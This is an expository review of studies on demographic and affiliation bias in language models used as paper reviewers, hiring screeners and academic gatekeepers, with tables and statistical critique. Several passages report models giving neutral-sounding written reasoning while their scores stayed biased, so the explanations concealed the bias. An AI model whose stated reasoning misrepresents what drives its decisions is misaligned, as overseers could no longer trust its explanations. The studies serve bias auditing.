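The form of the question can matter as much as the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 comparisons between names remained significant after correction, and switching from rating applicants to ranking them had effects comparable to those of race and gender. The same paper describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same identity could change the size and even the direction of the measured bias.

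Units add another complication. Many audits report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

When a model gives nearly the same score every time, the standard deviation is small, so d can be large even if the gap in scores is small. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, reports some values above 2 and attributes the largest partly to this. Similarly, if a reviewing model's scores for a paper had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a gap of 0.2 points between authors would give a d of 2, far above the usual threshold for a large effect. Because models tend to give papers similar scores, a gap in points is easier to interpret than d.

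No audit published in 2026 appears to have varied the author's race while testing a newer model on academic papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open-weight models on recent conference submissions but changed only the affiliation. GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality in hiring is encouraging, but it was measured using one-word decisions about entry-level applicants. It is unknown whether current models treat papers by Black, Hispanic or Asian authors differently.

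### Does telling the model to be fair help?

Adding text to the prompt is a simple remedy, but results have been mixed. An and colleagues added a job posting with an equal-opportunity statement, and Gaebler and colleagues told the model to follow the anti-discrimination guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. GPT-3.5's bias remained in both studies. Other early studies reported that a plain instruction to ignore race and gender largely removed the gaps.

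Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. They tested four, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models showed little bias when given a bare résumé and a short prompt. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, even though every prompt still contained one of the fairness instructions. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

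These gaps favored Black people, which complicates the idea that post-training merely hides an old bias against them. If it did, and a realistic prompt weakened the effect of that training, the old bias should have returned. The gaps look more like an overcorrection that the instructions usually suppress.

When Karvonen and Marks had the models reason in writing before deciding, the models gave neutral justifications for biased decisions, so their explanations didn't reveal the bias. An editor checking an AI review for racial bias would have the same difficulty detecting it.

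The models also showed racial bias when the résumé had no name but listed membership in a college alumni network. Karvonen and Marks used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing. A journal that hid authors' names but showed their universities could therefore still reveal the likely race of some American authors. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges differ in more than race, but the gap between the two groups shrank when they removed information about race from inside the model.

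They did this by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. First they recorded the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then found b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and moved every new activation v to it:

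v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction, and u has length 1. After the edit, every candidate has the same position, b, so the model can't use that direction to tell Black and white candidates apart. A similar edit does the same for gender. The remaining gaps were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3.

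The method requires access to the model's internals, so a journal could use it on an open-weight model but not on one it can use only through a company's service. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on hiring. Howell and colleagues recommend hiding the author's identity and leave other remedies to future work. A prompt for paper review typically names a selective journal and describes its standards, and similar details caused trouble in the realistic hiring prompts. An editor who adds a fairness instruction would need to test it with the full review prompt, since success with a simpler one is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

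## Experiments that change the author's institution or country

Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored the same paper slightly lower when its author worked at a less prestigious university. The four universities they used were all American, so they couldn't test for an effect of country. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) used affiliations from nine countries, which allows some comparison of regions as well as universities.

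### Sixteen institutions and 252 submissions

The papers were 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, with 12 from each of 21 subfields. The conference had accepted half of them and rejected the rest, whereas Howell's ten papers had all been published. Nine models, released in 2024 and early 2025, reviewed every paper. The prompt contained the title, one author with one affiliation, the abstract and the full text, along with instructions to be "extremely selective and critical" and to return strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 10.

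Macharla Vasu and colleagues used published rankings to choose eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions. For each country they picked one male and one female name that are common there, and used the same two names at every institution in that country. Yichen Li, for example, appears at both Tsinghua University and Henan University. Each paper therefore had 32 versions, and each of the 16 versions with a higher-ranked institution could be compared with each of the 16 with a lower-ranked one:

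16 × 16 = 256 comparisons per paper

In each comparison, the version with the higher rating wins.

### Hard and soft ratings

The researchers recorded two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the whole number that the model outputs when it always takes the most probable next piece of text. The soft rating uses the probabilities behind that choice. The researchers kept the model's written comments fixed, read off the probability it gave to each score r from 1 to 10, and calculated the average:

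soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

In an invented example, a model reviews one paper under two Chinese affiliations:

| Score | Probability with Tsinghua | Probability with Henan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 35% |
| 7 | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% |
| **Hard rating** | 7 | 7 |
| **Soft rating** | 6.90 | 6.70 |

The hard ratings tie, while the soft ratings favour Tsinghua by 0.20 points.

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions. These results are percentages of comparisons for papers that ICLR had accepted. The researchers report soft ratings only for the seven open-weight models.

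| Model | Hard: higher-ranked wins | Hard: lower-ranked wins | Soft: higher-ranked wins | Soft: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 | 5.5 | 65.3 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 | 9.5 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 | 9.4 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
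| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 68.6 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 52.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 27.7 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The results for rejected papers were similar, with a slightly larger gap in most models.

The contrast is most striking for Ministral 8B, where higher-ranked institutions won only 4.3% of hard comparisons but 68.6% of soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a hidden bias that post-training may mask without removing.

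That explanation isn't necessary. Most of the increase comes from breaking ties, which also raised the lower-ranked institutions' wins from 1.5% to 26.6%. With ties left out, higher-ranked institutions won 74% of Ministral's hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones. Their share fell from 70% to 63% for QwQ and rose from 61% to 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. The soft ratings show the preference in many more comparisons, but it isn't consistently more lopsided. Rounding to a whole number hides any small difference, whether or not training has suppressed it.

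A win also carries no information about size. Two soft ratings that differ by 0.01 points count as a win, just like two that differ by a full point. The hard ratings allow a rough estimate of the average gap, because in nearly all the examples the researchers print, the two ratings are one point apart. If every win were by one point, the gap for GPT-4o mini would be

0.153 − 0.062 = 0.09 points

on the ten-point scale, or about 1% of its range. Howell and colleagues found gaps of 0.36 and 0.83 points on a 100-point scale for the same model, so the two studies roughly agree. The gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would be about twice as large, at 0.18 points, and the gap for Llama 3.1 70B would be below 0.01.

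The preference was statistically significant in every model. In a separate test that counted papers instead of pairs, the higher-ranked side won from 64.5% of the time (DeepSeek R1 8B) to 94.2% (GPT-4o mini). These percentages seem to leave out ties, because the confidence interval and p-value for Llama 3.1 70B's 90.5% fit 19 wins in only 21 papers. A high percentage therefore means that the model rarely favoured the lower-ranked side, not that affiliation often changed the rating.

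### Comparisons within one country

The two groups differ in region as well as rank. None of the higher-ranked institutions is in Africa, and four of the lower-ranked ones are in countries not represented in the higher-ranked group. The overall gap could therefore reflect country, prestige or the authors' names. Results for individual institutions help narrow down these explanations.

The table gives the share of comparisons that each institution won against the opposite group, using hard ratings and averaging the published rates over the nine models:

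| Country | Higher-ranked institutions | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT 14.0%, Carnegie Mellon 13.2% | Texas A&M–Kingsville 6.4%, Savannah State 5.3% |
| Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems 14.1%, TU Munich 12.9% | Rostock 7.1% |
| China | Tsinghua 12.2%, Peking 12.1% | Henan 6.0% |
| Switzerland | ETH Zurich 13.0% | – |
| United Kingdom | Cambridge 12.9% | – |
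| Vietnam | – | Dong A 6.1% |
| Nigeria | – | Lagos 6.0% |
| Zimbabwe | – | Midlands State 5.5% |
| Ethiopia | – | Gondar 5.4% |

Each institution was compared only with institutions in the other group, so Tsinghua never faced Henan and TU Munich never faced Rostock. But the lower-ranked institutions all faced the same eight opponents, so their rates can be compared with one another. If the models had responded mainly to country, Henan should have done much better than the universities in Vietnam and Nigeria, since two Chinese universities are in the winning group, but it did about the same. Rostock did best of the eight lower-ranked institutions, which might reflect some advantage for Germany, but an American university came last, below all three African ones.

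The paper's heatmaps directly compare four institutions for each model, including several American pairs. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B gave the higher rating to the MIT version of 52 papers and the Savannah State version of 22, with ties on the rest. The author's name and country were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

Three heatmaps include MIT, Savannah State and Midlands State in Zimbabwe. They show how much changing the country adds to changing the rank. Each cell gives the number of papers, out of 252, on which each side had the higher rating:

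| Model | MIT against Savannah State | MIT against Midlands State | Savannah State against Midlands State |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 72 to 22 | 66 to 27 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 to 13 | 56 to 10 | 32 to 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 to 2 | 13 to 3 | 5 to 4 |

MIT's lead over a lower-ranked American university was about as large as its lead over a lower-ranked Zimbabwean one. The comparison in the last column changes both the country and the author's name, from Liam Smith or Olivia Johnson to Tatenda Moyo or Tariro Ndlovu, and chance could easily produce all three differences. For these models, most of the affiliation effect therefore seems to come from the institution's standing. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B also rated Tsinghua above Savannah State on 57 papers and below it on 22, even though Savannah State is in the United States.

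Two results hint that something besides rank may matter. Tsinghua and Peking have the lowest averages among the higher-ranked institutions, and one or the other came last in that group for seven of the nine models. Llama 3.1 70B, however, put Peking first. A small penalty for China or for Chinese names would explain this pattern, but so would a tendency to treat these two universities as slightly less eminent than the other six.

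The results also hint at racial bias. Savannah State, a historically Black university, had a lower win rate than Texas A&M–Kingsville in all nine models, although the author names were the same for both. Karvonen and Marks had found that models can respond to a college's racial associations in hiring. But Savannah State is also smaller and does less research, which could also explain the gap. The nine models reviewed the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. A better test would compare several historically Black universities with other universities of the same size and rank.

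### How often the affiliation changed the decision

To translate ratings into decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a threshold for acceptance from each model's ratings of the papers without any author. They then counted the papers that crossed it when an author and affiliation appeared. They report this for four models:

| Model | Accepted → rejected: higher-ranked | Accepted → rejected: lower-ranked | Rejected → accepted: higher-ranked | Rejected → accepted: lower-ranked |
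|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

The researchers emphasise that QwQ moved 21.4% of rejected papers to acceptance when the author was at a higher-ranked institution, but it also moved 17.5% of them when the author was at a lower-ranked one. Most of those changes can't be due to prestige, since adding almost any author to the prompt seems to have produced them. The difference of about 4 percentage points is a better measure of the effect of the institution's rank. In the table, these differences range from 2 to 7 points.

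Even that effect matters to the affected authors. The sample had 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers, and the percentages fit counts out of 126. On that basis, Gemini rejected nine more of the accepted papers under lower-ranked affiliations than under higher-ranked ones, and accepted eight fewer of the rejected papers.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the threshold. The paper describes it as the 31.7th percentile of the model's ratings, based on the conference's acceptance rate. Taken literally, that threshold would accept about two thirds of the papers instead of one third. Whole-number ratings make the problem worse, because many papers share the same score and a one-point difference can put all of them on the other side of the threshold.

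### What the reviews wrote about affiliation

Some reviews mentioned the institution openly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave a paper on autonomous driving an 8 when the author's affiliation was Peking University and a 6 when it was the University of Lagos. The Lagos review listed the affiliation as a minor concern that "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

The paper described the same experiments in both cases, so a reader could see that the author had found the resources to run them. A shortage of equipment might be a reason to question whether someone could carry out a proposed project, but it is a poor reason to mark down a finished one. The remark might still express doubt that the experiments took place as described, which is the usual argument for considering an author's affiliation.

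Gemini's reviews contained similar comments about Midlands State and Savannah State, including one about a possible lack of "resources and expertise" at Savannah State. The concern was therefore not confined to poor countries. The reviews never mentioned a higher-ranked affiliation.

QwQ 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, behaved less consistently. It often called an affiliation with MIT, Carnegie Mellon or ETH Zurich a good sign. For one paper with a Savannah State affiliation, it wrote that the university might not be a top institution but that this "shouldn't affect the review". It then gave the paper 7, one point less than it gave the same paper with a Tsinghua affiliation. On another paper, it wrote that an author at Savannah State might be submitting to a leading conference for the first time. It gave that version 8 and the MIT version 7, which the researchers call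 overcompensation.

These selected examples don't show how often an affiliation caused a change in the rating. Any change to the prompt can alter a model's comments and therefore its score. The examples do show that a statement of neutrality in a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee a neutral score, as Karvonen and Marks also found in hiring.

An author's publication record affected the models' ratings more than the author's institution did. In another test, Macharla Vasu and colleagues stated that the author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. For accepted papers from a higher-ranked institution, GPT-4o mini rated the version with 100 publications higher 42.9% of the time, and never rated the version with none higher. Models also favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate in most settings. Models may therefore use affiliation partly as a proxy for a record they aren't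 given. The researchers compared long and short records within the same type of affiliation, so the test doesn't show whether stating the record would shrink the gap between institutions.

### Economics and medicine

Other affiliation experiments cover different fields but offer less information about country. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on 330 published papers, three from each of 110 economics journals. The models acted as reviewers for a leading journal and gave verdicts from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

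Each paper appeared once under each of six institutions, once under each of 20 author names, and once with no author information:

330 × (6 + 20 + 1) = 8,910 versions

Half of the names belonged to prominent economists and half were random. The six institutions were MIT and Harvard in the United States, the London School of Economics in the United Kingdom, the University of Cape Town in South Africa, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. The researchers chose the first three for their world-famous economics departments and the others because theirs are less well known abroad.

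Models rated papers higher under elite institutions than with no author shown. The abstract reports this for GPT, Gemma and Llama, while the introduction reports it for all four models. The direction agrees with the results on machine learning papers. However, every famous department in this design is in the United States or Britain, and every lesser-known one is in Africa or Asia. The design therefore can't separate a preference for elite institutions from a preference for two English-speaking countries, since it has no lesser-known American department to compare with Chulalongkorn and no famous Asian one to compare with Harvard.

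If a model scores a paper from MIT higher than an anonymous baseline, MIT's name helps. That comparison doesn't show that Cape Town's name hurts, because a paper from Cape Town might score the same as the anonymous one.

The models also differed in leniency, which makes effects measured in points hard to compare between models. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' main experiment, in which the models read anonymised papers, Llama gave an average score of 5.72 out of 6, Claude 4.77, Gemma 3.74 and GPT 3.69.

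In medicine, the evidence began with *Affiliation bias in peer review of abstracts by a large language model* (von Wedel et al., 2024), which combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and had GPT-3.5 accept or reject them. Acceptance rates were 1.7% higher for more prestigious affiliations, compared with a 12.5% difference in earlier reports on human reviewers. This is encouraging for AI review, although the human figure comes from other studies with different submissions. The study also used only abstracts, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

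*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, February 2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. Five open-weight models (Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek R1 model) guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 recent papers on organ transplantation came from. They did this with no affiliation listed, with the US National Institutes of Health listed, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute listed, which came last in the ranking the researchers used.

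No model's guesses depended significantly on the affiliation. Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) came closest to significance. Qwen placed more papers in the bottom quarter when the affiliation was prestigious, the reverse of the expected bias.

This finding is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The most accurate model placed only 35% of papers in the right quarter, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the models mostly chose the two middle quarters whatever the paper. If their judgements barely change with the paper, they may not change with the affiliation either. The statistical test also treated the three readings of each paper as unrelated, although comparing readings of the same paper with each other would have been more sensitive. Both institutions are American, so the experiment didn't test the effect of country. Walter Reed is also a well-known research institute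 that many reviewers would not consider obscure.

### Agreeing with a statement from a Chinese author

Some experiments state an author's nationality without putting an affiliation on a paper. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models make 192,000 judgements of written statements. The models agreed less with a statement when the prompt described its author as Chinese.

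This is clearer evidence of a nationality effect than the slightly lower win rates of Tsinghua and Peking, because the prompt names no university whose reputation could also affect the evaluation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as evidence that information about the source can by itself change a model's evaluation.

Agreeing with a statement is different from judging the quality of research. A reviewer can disagree with a paper's conclusion and still find its methods sound. A short statement also contains much less information to evaluate than a full paper with data and proofs, so information about the author may affect a model's evaluation more. The result is most relevant to fields in which reviewers assess contested claims, and to reviews based on an abstract alone. It doesn't show how many points a Chinese author would lose.

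### Choosing who gets an article

In email experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people replied less often to some foreign students. Those experiments inspired *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), which had five language models play a university professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open-weight models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

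The researchers first ran a pilot in which each model received one request at a time, from someone in either the Global North or the Global South. Every model approved every request, which left no differences to measure, so they changed the task. In the main experiment, two people of the same academic rank make equally polite requests, one from each region, and the professor can share with only one of them. The prompt gives each person's country but no names or institutions.

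The countries came from a published list with 32 in the Global North and 80 in the Global South. The researchers used every pair, in both orders, for three resources and four academic ranks, from undergraduates to tenured professors:

32 × 80 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 models = 307,200 prompts

The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South. The overall figure is a mean, and the figures for each order are medians across the 12 combinations of resource and rank.

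| Model | Overall | North listed first | South listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 73.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 68.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 2.3% | 20.4% |

The three large models favoured the Global South and the two small ones favoured the Global North. AlDahoul and colleagues regard the small models' preference as practically important because these models can run on a laptop or phone, which makes them natural candidates for personal email assistants. It's unclear from this sample whether size, post-training or training data causes the split, because the large and small models differ in all three.

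Every model chose a person more often when the prompt listed them first. The effect was largest for Llama, which chose the first person in 95% of prompts that listed the Global North person first and 55% of those that listed the Global South person first. Position alone would have produced the same rate in both orders, so Llama also favored the Global North.

There are two ways to remove the effect of order. Llama chose the Global South in 5% of prompts in one order and 55% in the other, and the plain average is 30%. The researchers' regression averages log-odds instead:

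ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94 and ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, with an average of −1.37

which converts back to a probability of about 20%. This approach makes more allowance for the fact that a rate of 5% has little room to fall further. The two methods give different numbers but the same direction, and an experiment that used only one order would have produced either 5% or 55%.

Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of its responses, answering "Neither" or something similar and typically explaining that a choice based on nationality would be discriminatory. That objection applies equally to every prompt in the experiment, but Claude chose by nationality in nearly 97% of them. Refusals were most common for datasets (8.2%) and almost never occurred for articles (0.1%). They were more common when the Global North came first (5.7%) than when it came second (1.0%). If refusals count as not choosing the Global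 South, Claude's overall rate of choosing it falls from 80.5% to 78.2%. The other models almost never refused.

The results also depended on the resource requested, with the large models favouring the Global South most strongly for articles and least for CVs. When two tenured professors asked for a CV, GPT-4o and Claude chose each region about half the time. Only the CV prompt gave a purpose for the request, a study of AI in hiring, which may explain part of the difference.

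### National income or the regional label?

The large models could be favouring the Global South as a category, or they could be favouring people from poor countries. The list of countries makes it possible to separate these explanations, because its Global South includes rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore. AlDahoul and colleagues related each model's choices to the two countries' gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 2023. One of their regressions has the form

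ln(P / (1 − P)) = γ₀ + γ₁ × log₁₀(GDP_S / GDP_N) + effect of order

Here P is the probability that the model chooses the person from the Global South, and GDP_S and GDP_N are the incomes of the two countries. If the incomes are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the income term disappears. Any remaining preference is then attributed to region rather than income.

| Model | Chance of choosing the South at equal income | 95% confidence interval |
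|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 36% to 59% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 23% to 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 8% to 20% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 11% | 6% to 19% |

The large models' preference for the Global South mostly disappears, and GPT-4o's reverses. In a related regression with the two incomes entered separately, making the Global South country ten times poorer multiplied the odds of choosing it by about nine or ten. That would raise a 50% chance of selection to about 90%. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won nearly every comparison, while Qatar, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the least successful countries in the Global South.

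The equal-income figures are less certain than the overall rates. The Global South country was richer in only 6.3% of the pairs, so the estimate relies on a small part of the data and on the assumed shape of the relationship. But in those pairs, the large models chose the Global South only 38% to 44% of the time, which directly supports the conclusion.

The small models favoured the Global North even at equal income, and income had no significant effect on their choices. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that these models choose by regional label. The results for individual countries only partly fit this conclusion. When the researchers asked it directly, Gemma classified Singapore, China and several Gulf states as part of the Global North, but it chose Singapore in most comparisons and rarely chose the others. Within the Global North, it chose Monaco in only 30% of comparisons and the Netherlands,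 Sweden and the United Kingdom in 99%. How much research the model associates with a country might explain these choices better than income or a regional label.

### Why the results point in different directions

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite would take points off a paper by a researcher in Lagos, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably give the same researcher an article. The two models differ, but the tasks alone could produce this contrast, because an assumption that a country lacks resources can lower a model's rating of a paper's quality and also make the model more likely to help a researcher there. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's review raised a lack of resources as a concern about the work. When the large models chose a person from the Global South, their explanations often mentioned limited resources as a reason to help.

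These explanations deserve some caution because the models wrote them after stating their choice, but the pattern of choices supports them, at least for the large models. In a further experiment, where the requesters came from one country and differed in academic rank, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor. This fits a rule of helping people who have less. A reviewer who applied that rule to papers would favour undergraduates, whereas the models in Macharla Vasu's study generally rated senior researchers higher.

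A model's agreement with a statement does not involve the speaker's need or the standard of their laboratory, but it may depend on how trustworthy or impartial the model rates the speaker on the subject. The speaker's nationality could lower that rating without affecting the model's other evaluations. A finding that models disagree more with Chinese authors is therefore compatible with there being almost no country effect among lower-ranked universities, and with a preference for requests from poor countries.

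The tasks also differ in how easily they reveal a small preference. Suppose a professor values a request from Ethiopia at 9.1 and one from Germany at 9.0. If the professor approves everything above 5, both people get the article and no bias appears. If only one can have it, the Ethiopian gets it every time, and would also get it every time if the German request were valued at 2.0. A model that chooses the Global South in 87% of pairs has a consistent preference, but the percentage doesn't show how strong it is.

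Soft ratings also force a winner, since they break the ties that hard ratings leave. In both cases, forcing a winner revealed a clear direction where the ordinary form of the task showed little or nothing. This doesn't make the preference an artefact, but its practical effect depends on how people use the model. An editor who asks for a separate score for each paper will mostly see ties, with the affiliation changing a minority of ratings. A slight preference could matter more when the editor has one place left and must choose between two papers of similar quality. None of these experiments tested how a model makes that choice.

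## Scores of real papers, and what remains when names are hidden

In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) had a model score real articles without the author line, which an editor worried about these effects could also delete. The average scores still differed by country.

### Scores by country

Thelwall and Kurt gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 117,650 articles from 26 fields. The prompt contained the guidelines for assessors in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. The model scored each article from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. The sample had up to about 1,000 articles per field from each of five years between 2003 and 2023, all from journals that published in all five years.

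The researchers then ran a separate regression for each field:

score = α + β × year + γ × log(length) + δ₁ × Canada + δ₂ × India + … + error

Length is the number of characters in the title and abstract. Each country variable marks articles whose first author works in that country. Only the ten countries with the most articles have their own variable, so each δ compares one of them with all the other countries combined.

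Articles by Canadian first authors scored higher than the comparison group in all 26 fields, significantly so in 21. Articles from most of the other nine countries also tended to score higher, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France and Germany. British authors did not score highest, although the criteria were British.

Year, length and country together explained an average of 12% of the variation in scores, ranging from 5% to 21% across fields. Year alone explained about 3.6% and length about 3.3%, which leaves roughly 5% for country if the three overlap little. As with the H1 Connect ratings, a small share of the variation doesn't rule out large gaps for countries with few authors. The comparison group also includes both Switzerland and Sudan, so the study can't show how authors from most poor countries fared.

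### Bias or better papers?

The model saw no names or affiliations, so it can't have reacted to a printed one. It could still have misjudged the texts. Suppose that a paper's score is S = Q + E, where Q is the score it deserves and E is the model's error. For two countries,

gap in scores = gap in quality + gap in errors

Thelwall and Kurt measured only the model's scores, and they conclude that the differences between countries could reflect bias, real differences in quality or both. They note that India spends a small share of its national income on research, which could lower the quality of its papers. The model could also produce the same scores by undervaluing good Indian papers.

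The type of journal also complicates the comparison. In veterinary science, medicine and agriculture, the lowest-scoring journals came disproportionately from countries where English is not the main language. Some of these journals published summaries for local practitioners, such as an overview of dental disease in pet rabbits. A low score for originality may be correct for such an article, but the regression attributes it partly to the author's country.

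Comparing the model with human experts can remove the quality term. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, did this for 89,744 articles submitted to the REF, again without author details. They ranked the articles in each field by model score and by expert score, then calculated

rank gain = model percentile − expert percentile

A group of excellent papers should rank highly on both the model's list and the experts', and so gain nothing. Papers with male first authors gained more than those with female first authors in 23 of 34 fields, and 11 of the 13 significant differences favoured men. But the REF destroys its scores for individual articles, so the researchers had to use each department's average as the expert score. A similar study by country would need expert scores for papers from around the world, and the REF covers only British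 universities. Such a study would also measure only how far the model's scores differ from the experts' scores, which may themselves be biased.

Without expert scores, researchers can compare two models. If both score the same papers on the same scale, the quality term cancels:

S₁ − S₂ = (Q + E₁) − (Q + E₂) = E₁ − E₂

In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) applied this idea to GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, using 73,489 articles from 15 life science journals. The word "China" appeared in 3.3% of the titles and abstracts that GPT-OSS-120B scored relatively high compared with Gemma, and in 2.0% of the others. Thelwall argues that such systematic differences prove that at least one model is biased.

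That proof holds only if the two models use the scale in the same way, and they didn't quite. GPT-OSS-120B's average scores for the 15 journals spanned 0.48 points, and Gemma's spanned 0.38. A model that spreads its scores more widely will appear to favour any topic that both models rate highly, even if they rank every paper in the same order. Using ranks, as Kousha and Thelwall did, would avoid this problem.

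Thelwall also compared articles within each journal, where quality should vary less. In two of the 15 journals, GPT-OSS-120B tended to give low scores to abstracts that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia, and in two it tended to give high scores to abstracts that mentioned China. This makes differences between journals an unlikely explanation, but the Romanian and Saudi papers may still have differed in method or quality from others in the same journal.

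### How an anonymous paper reveals its origin

Several parts of a paper can suggest where it comes from:

| Clue | What it may reveal | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| English usage | The author's first language | Language editing |
| Data and setting | A hospital, province or school system | Usually impossible without changing the study |
| Topic | A local crop, disease, law or language | Impossible |
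| Cited literature | National journals or the team's earlier work | Only partly, because reviewers need the references |
| Ethics approval | The institution whose committee gave it | Replace the name with a placeholder |
| Funding | A national agency | Leave it out until acceptance |

These clues don't all identify the same attribute. If Kenji Tanaka, the invented Brazilian researcher in Germany, studied patients in São Paulo, the data would suggest Brazil and the funder would suggest Germany. A model might then treat the paper as Brazilian work, even though its region, as defined here, is Germany.

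Some of these clues also affect what the paper is worth under the journal's criteria. The REF scale gives one star for nationally recognised quality and two for internationally recognised quality, so research of mainly local interest may score low even if a model applies the scale correctly. In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score 1,566 articles with at least one author based in Mauritius, for quality in the usual way and separately for value to Mauritius. The two scores had almost no correlation. Changing the criteria might help a funder in Mauritius that wants locally useful research, but hiding the authors won't.

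Human reviewers sometimes penalise regional topics openly. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a language model to search reviews at leading conferences on language technology for bias related to the language being studied. The model flagged 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and 0.37% of reviews of papers on English. Among the flagged reviews of papers on other languages, 71 were biased against the choice of language and 31 in favour of it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewing models judge the same study differently when its country is changed. This could be done with a paper whose location is incidental, such as one that tests a statistical method on hospital records.

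### Does non-native English lower the score?

Researchers have tested the effect of English usage with the content held nearly constant. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used 504 anonymised submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a style typical of native speakers and in one typical of non-native speakers. It also produced a version with confident wording and one with cautious wording. Six models then reviewed the versions separately. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher score, with ties making up the rest:

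| Model | Native-like | Non-native-like | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

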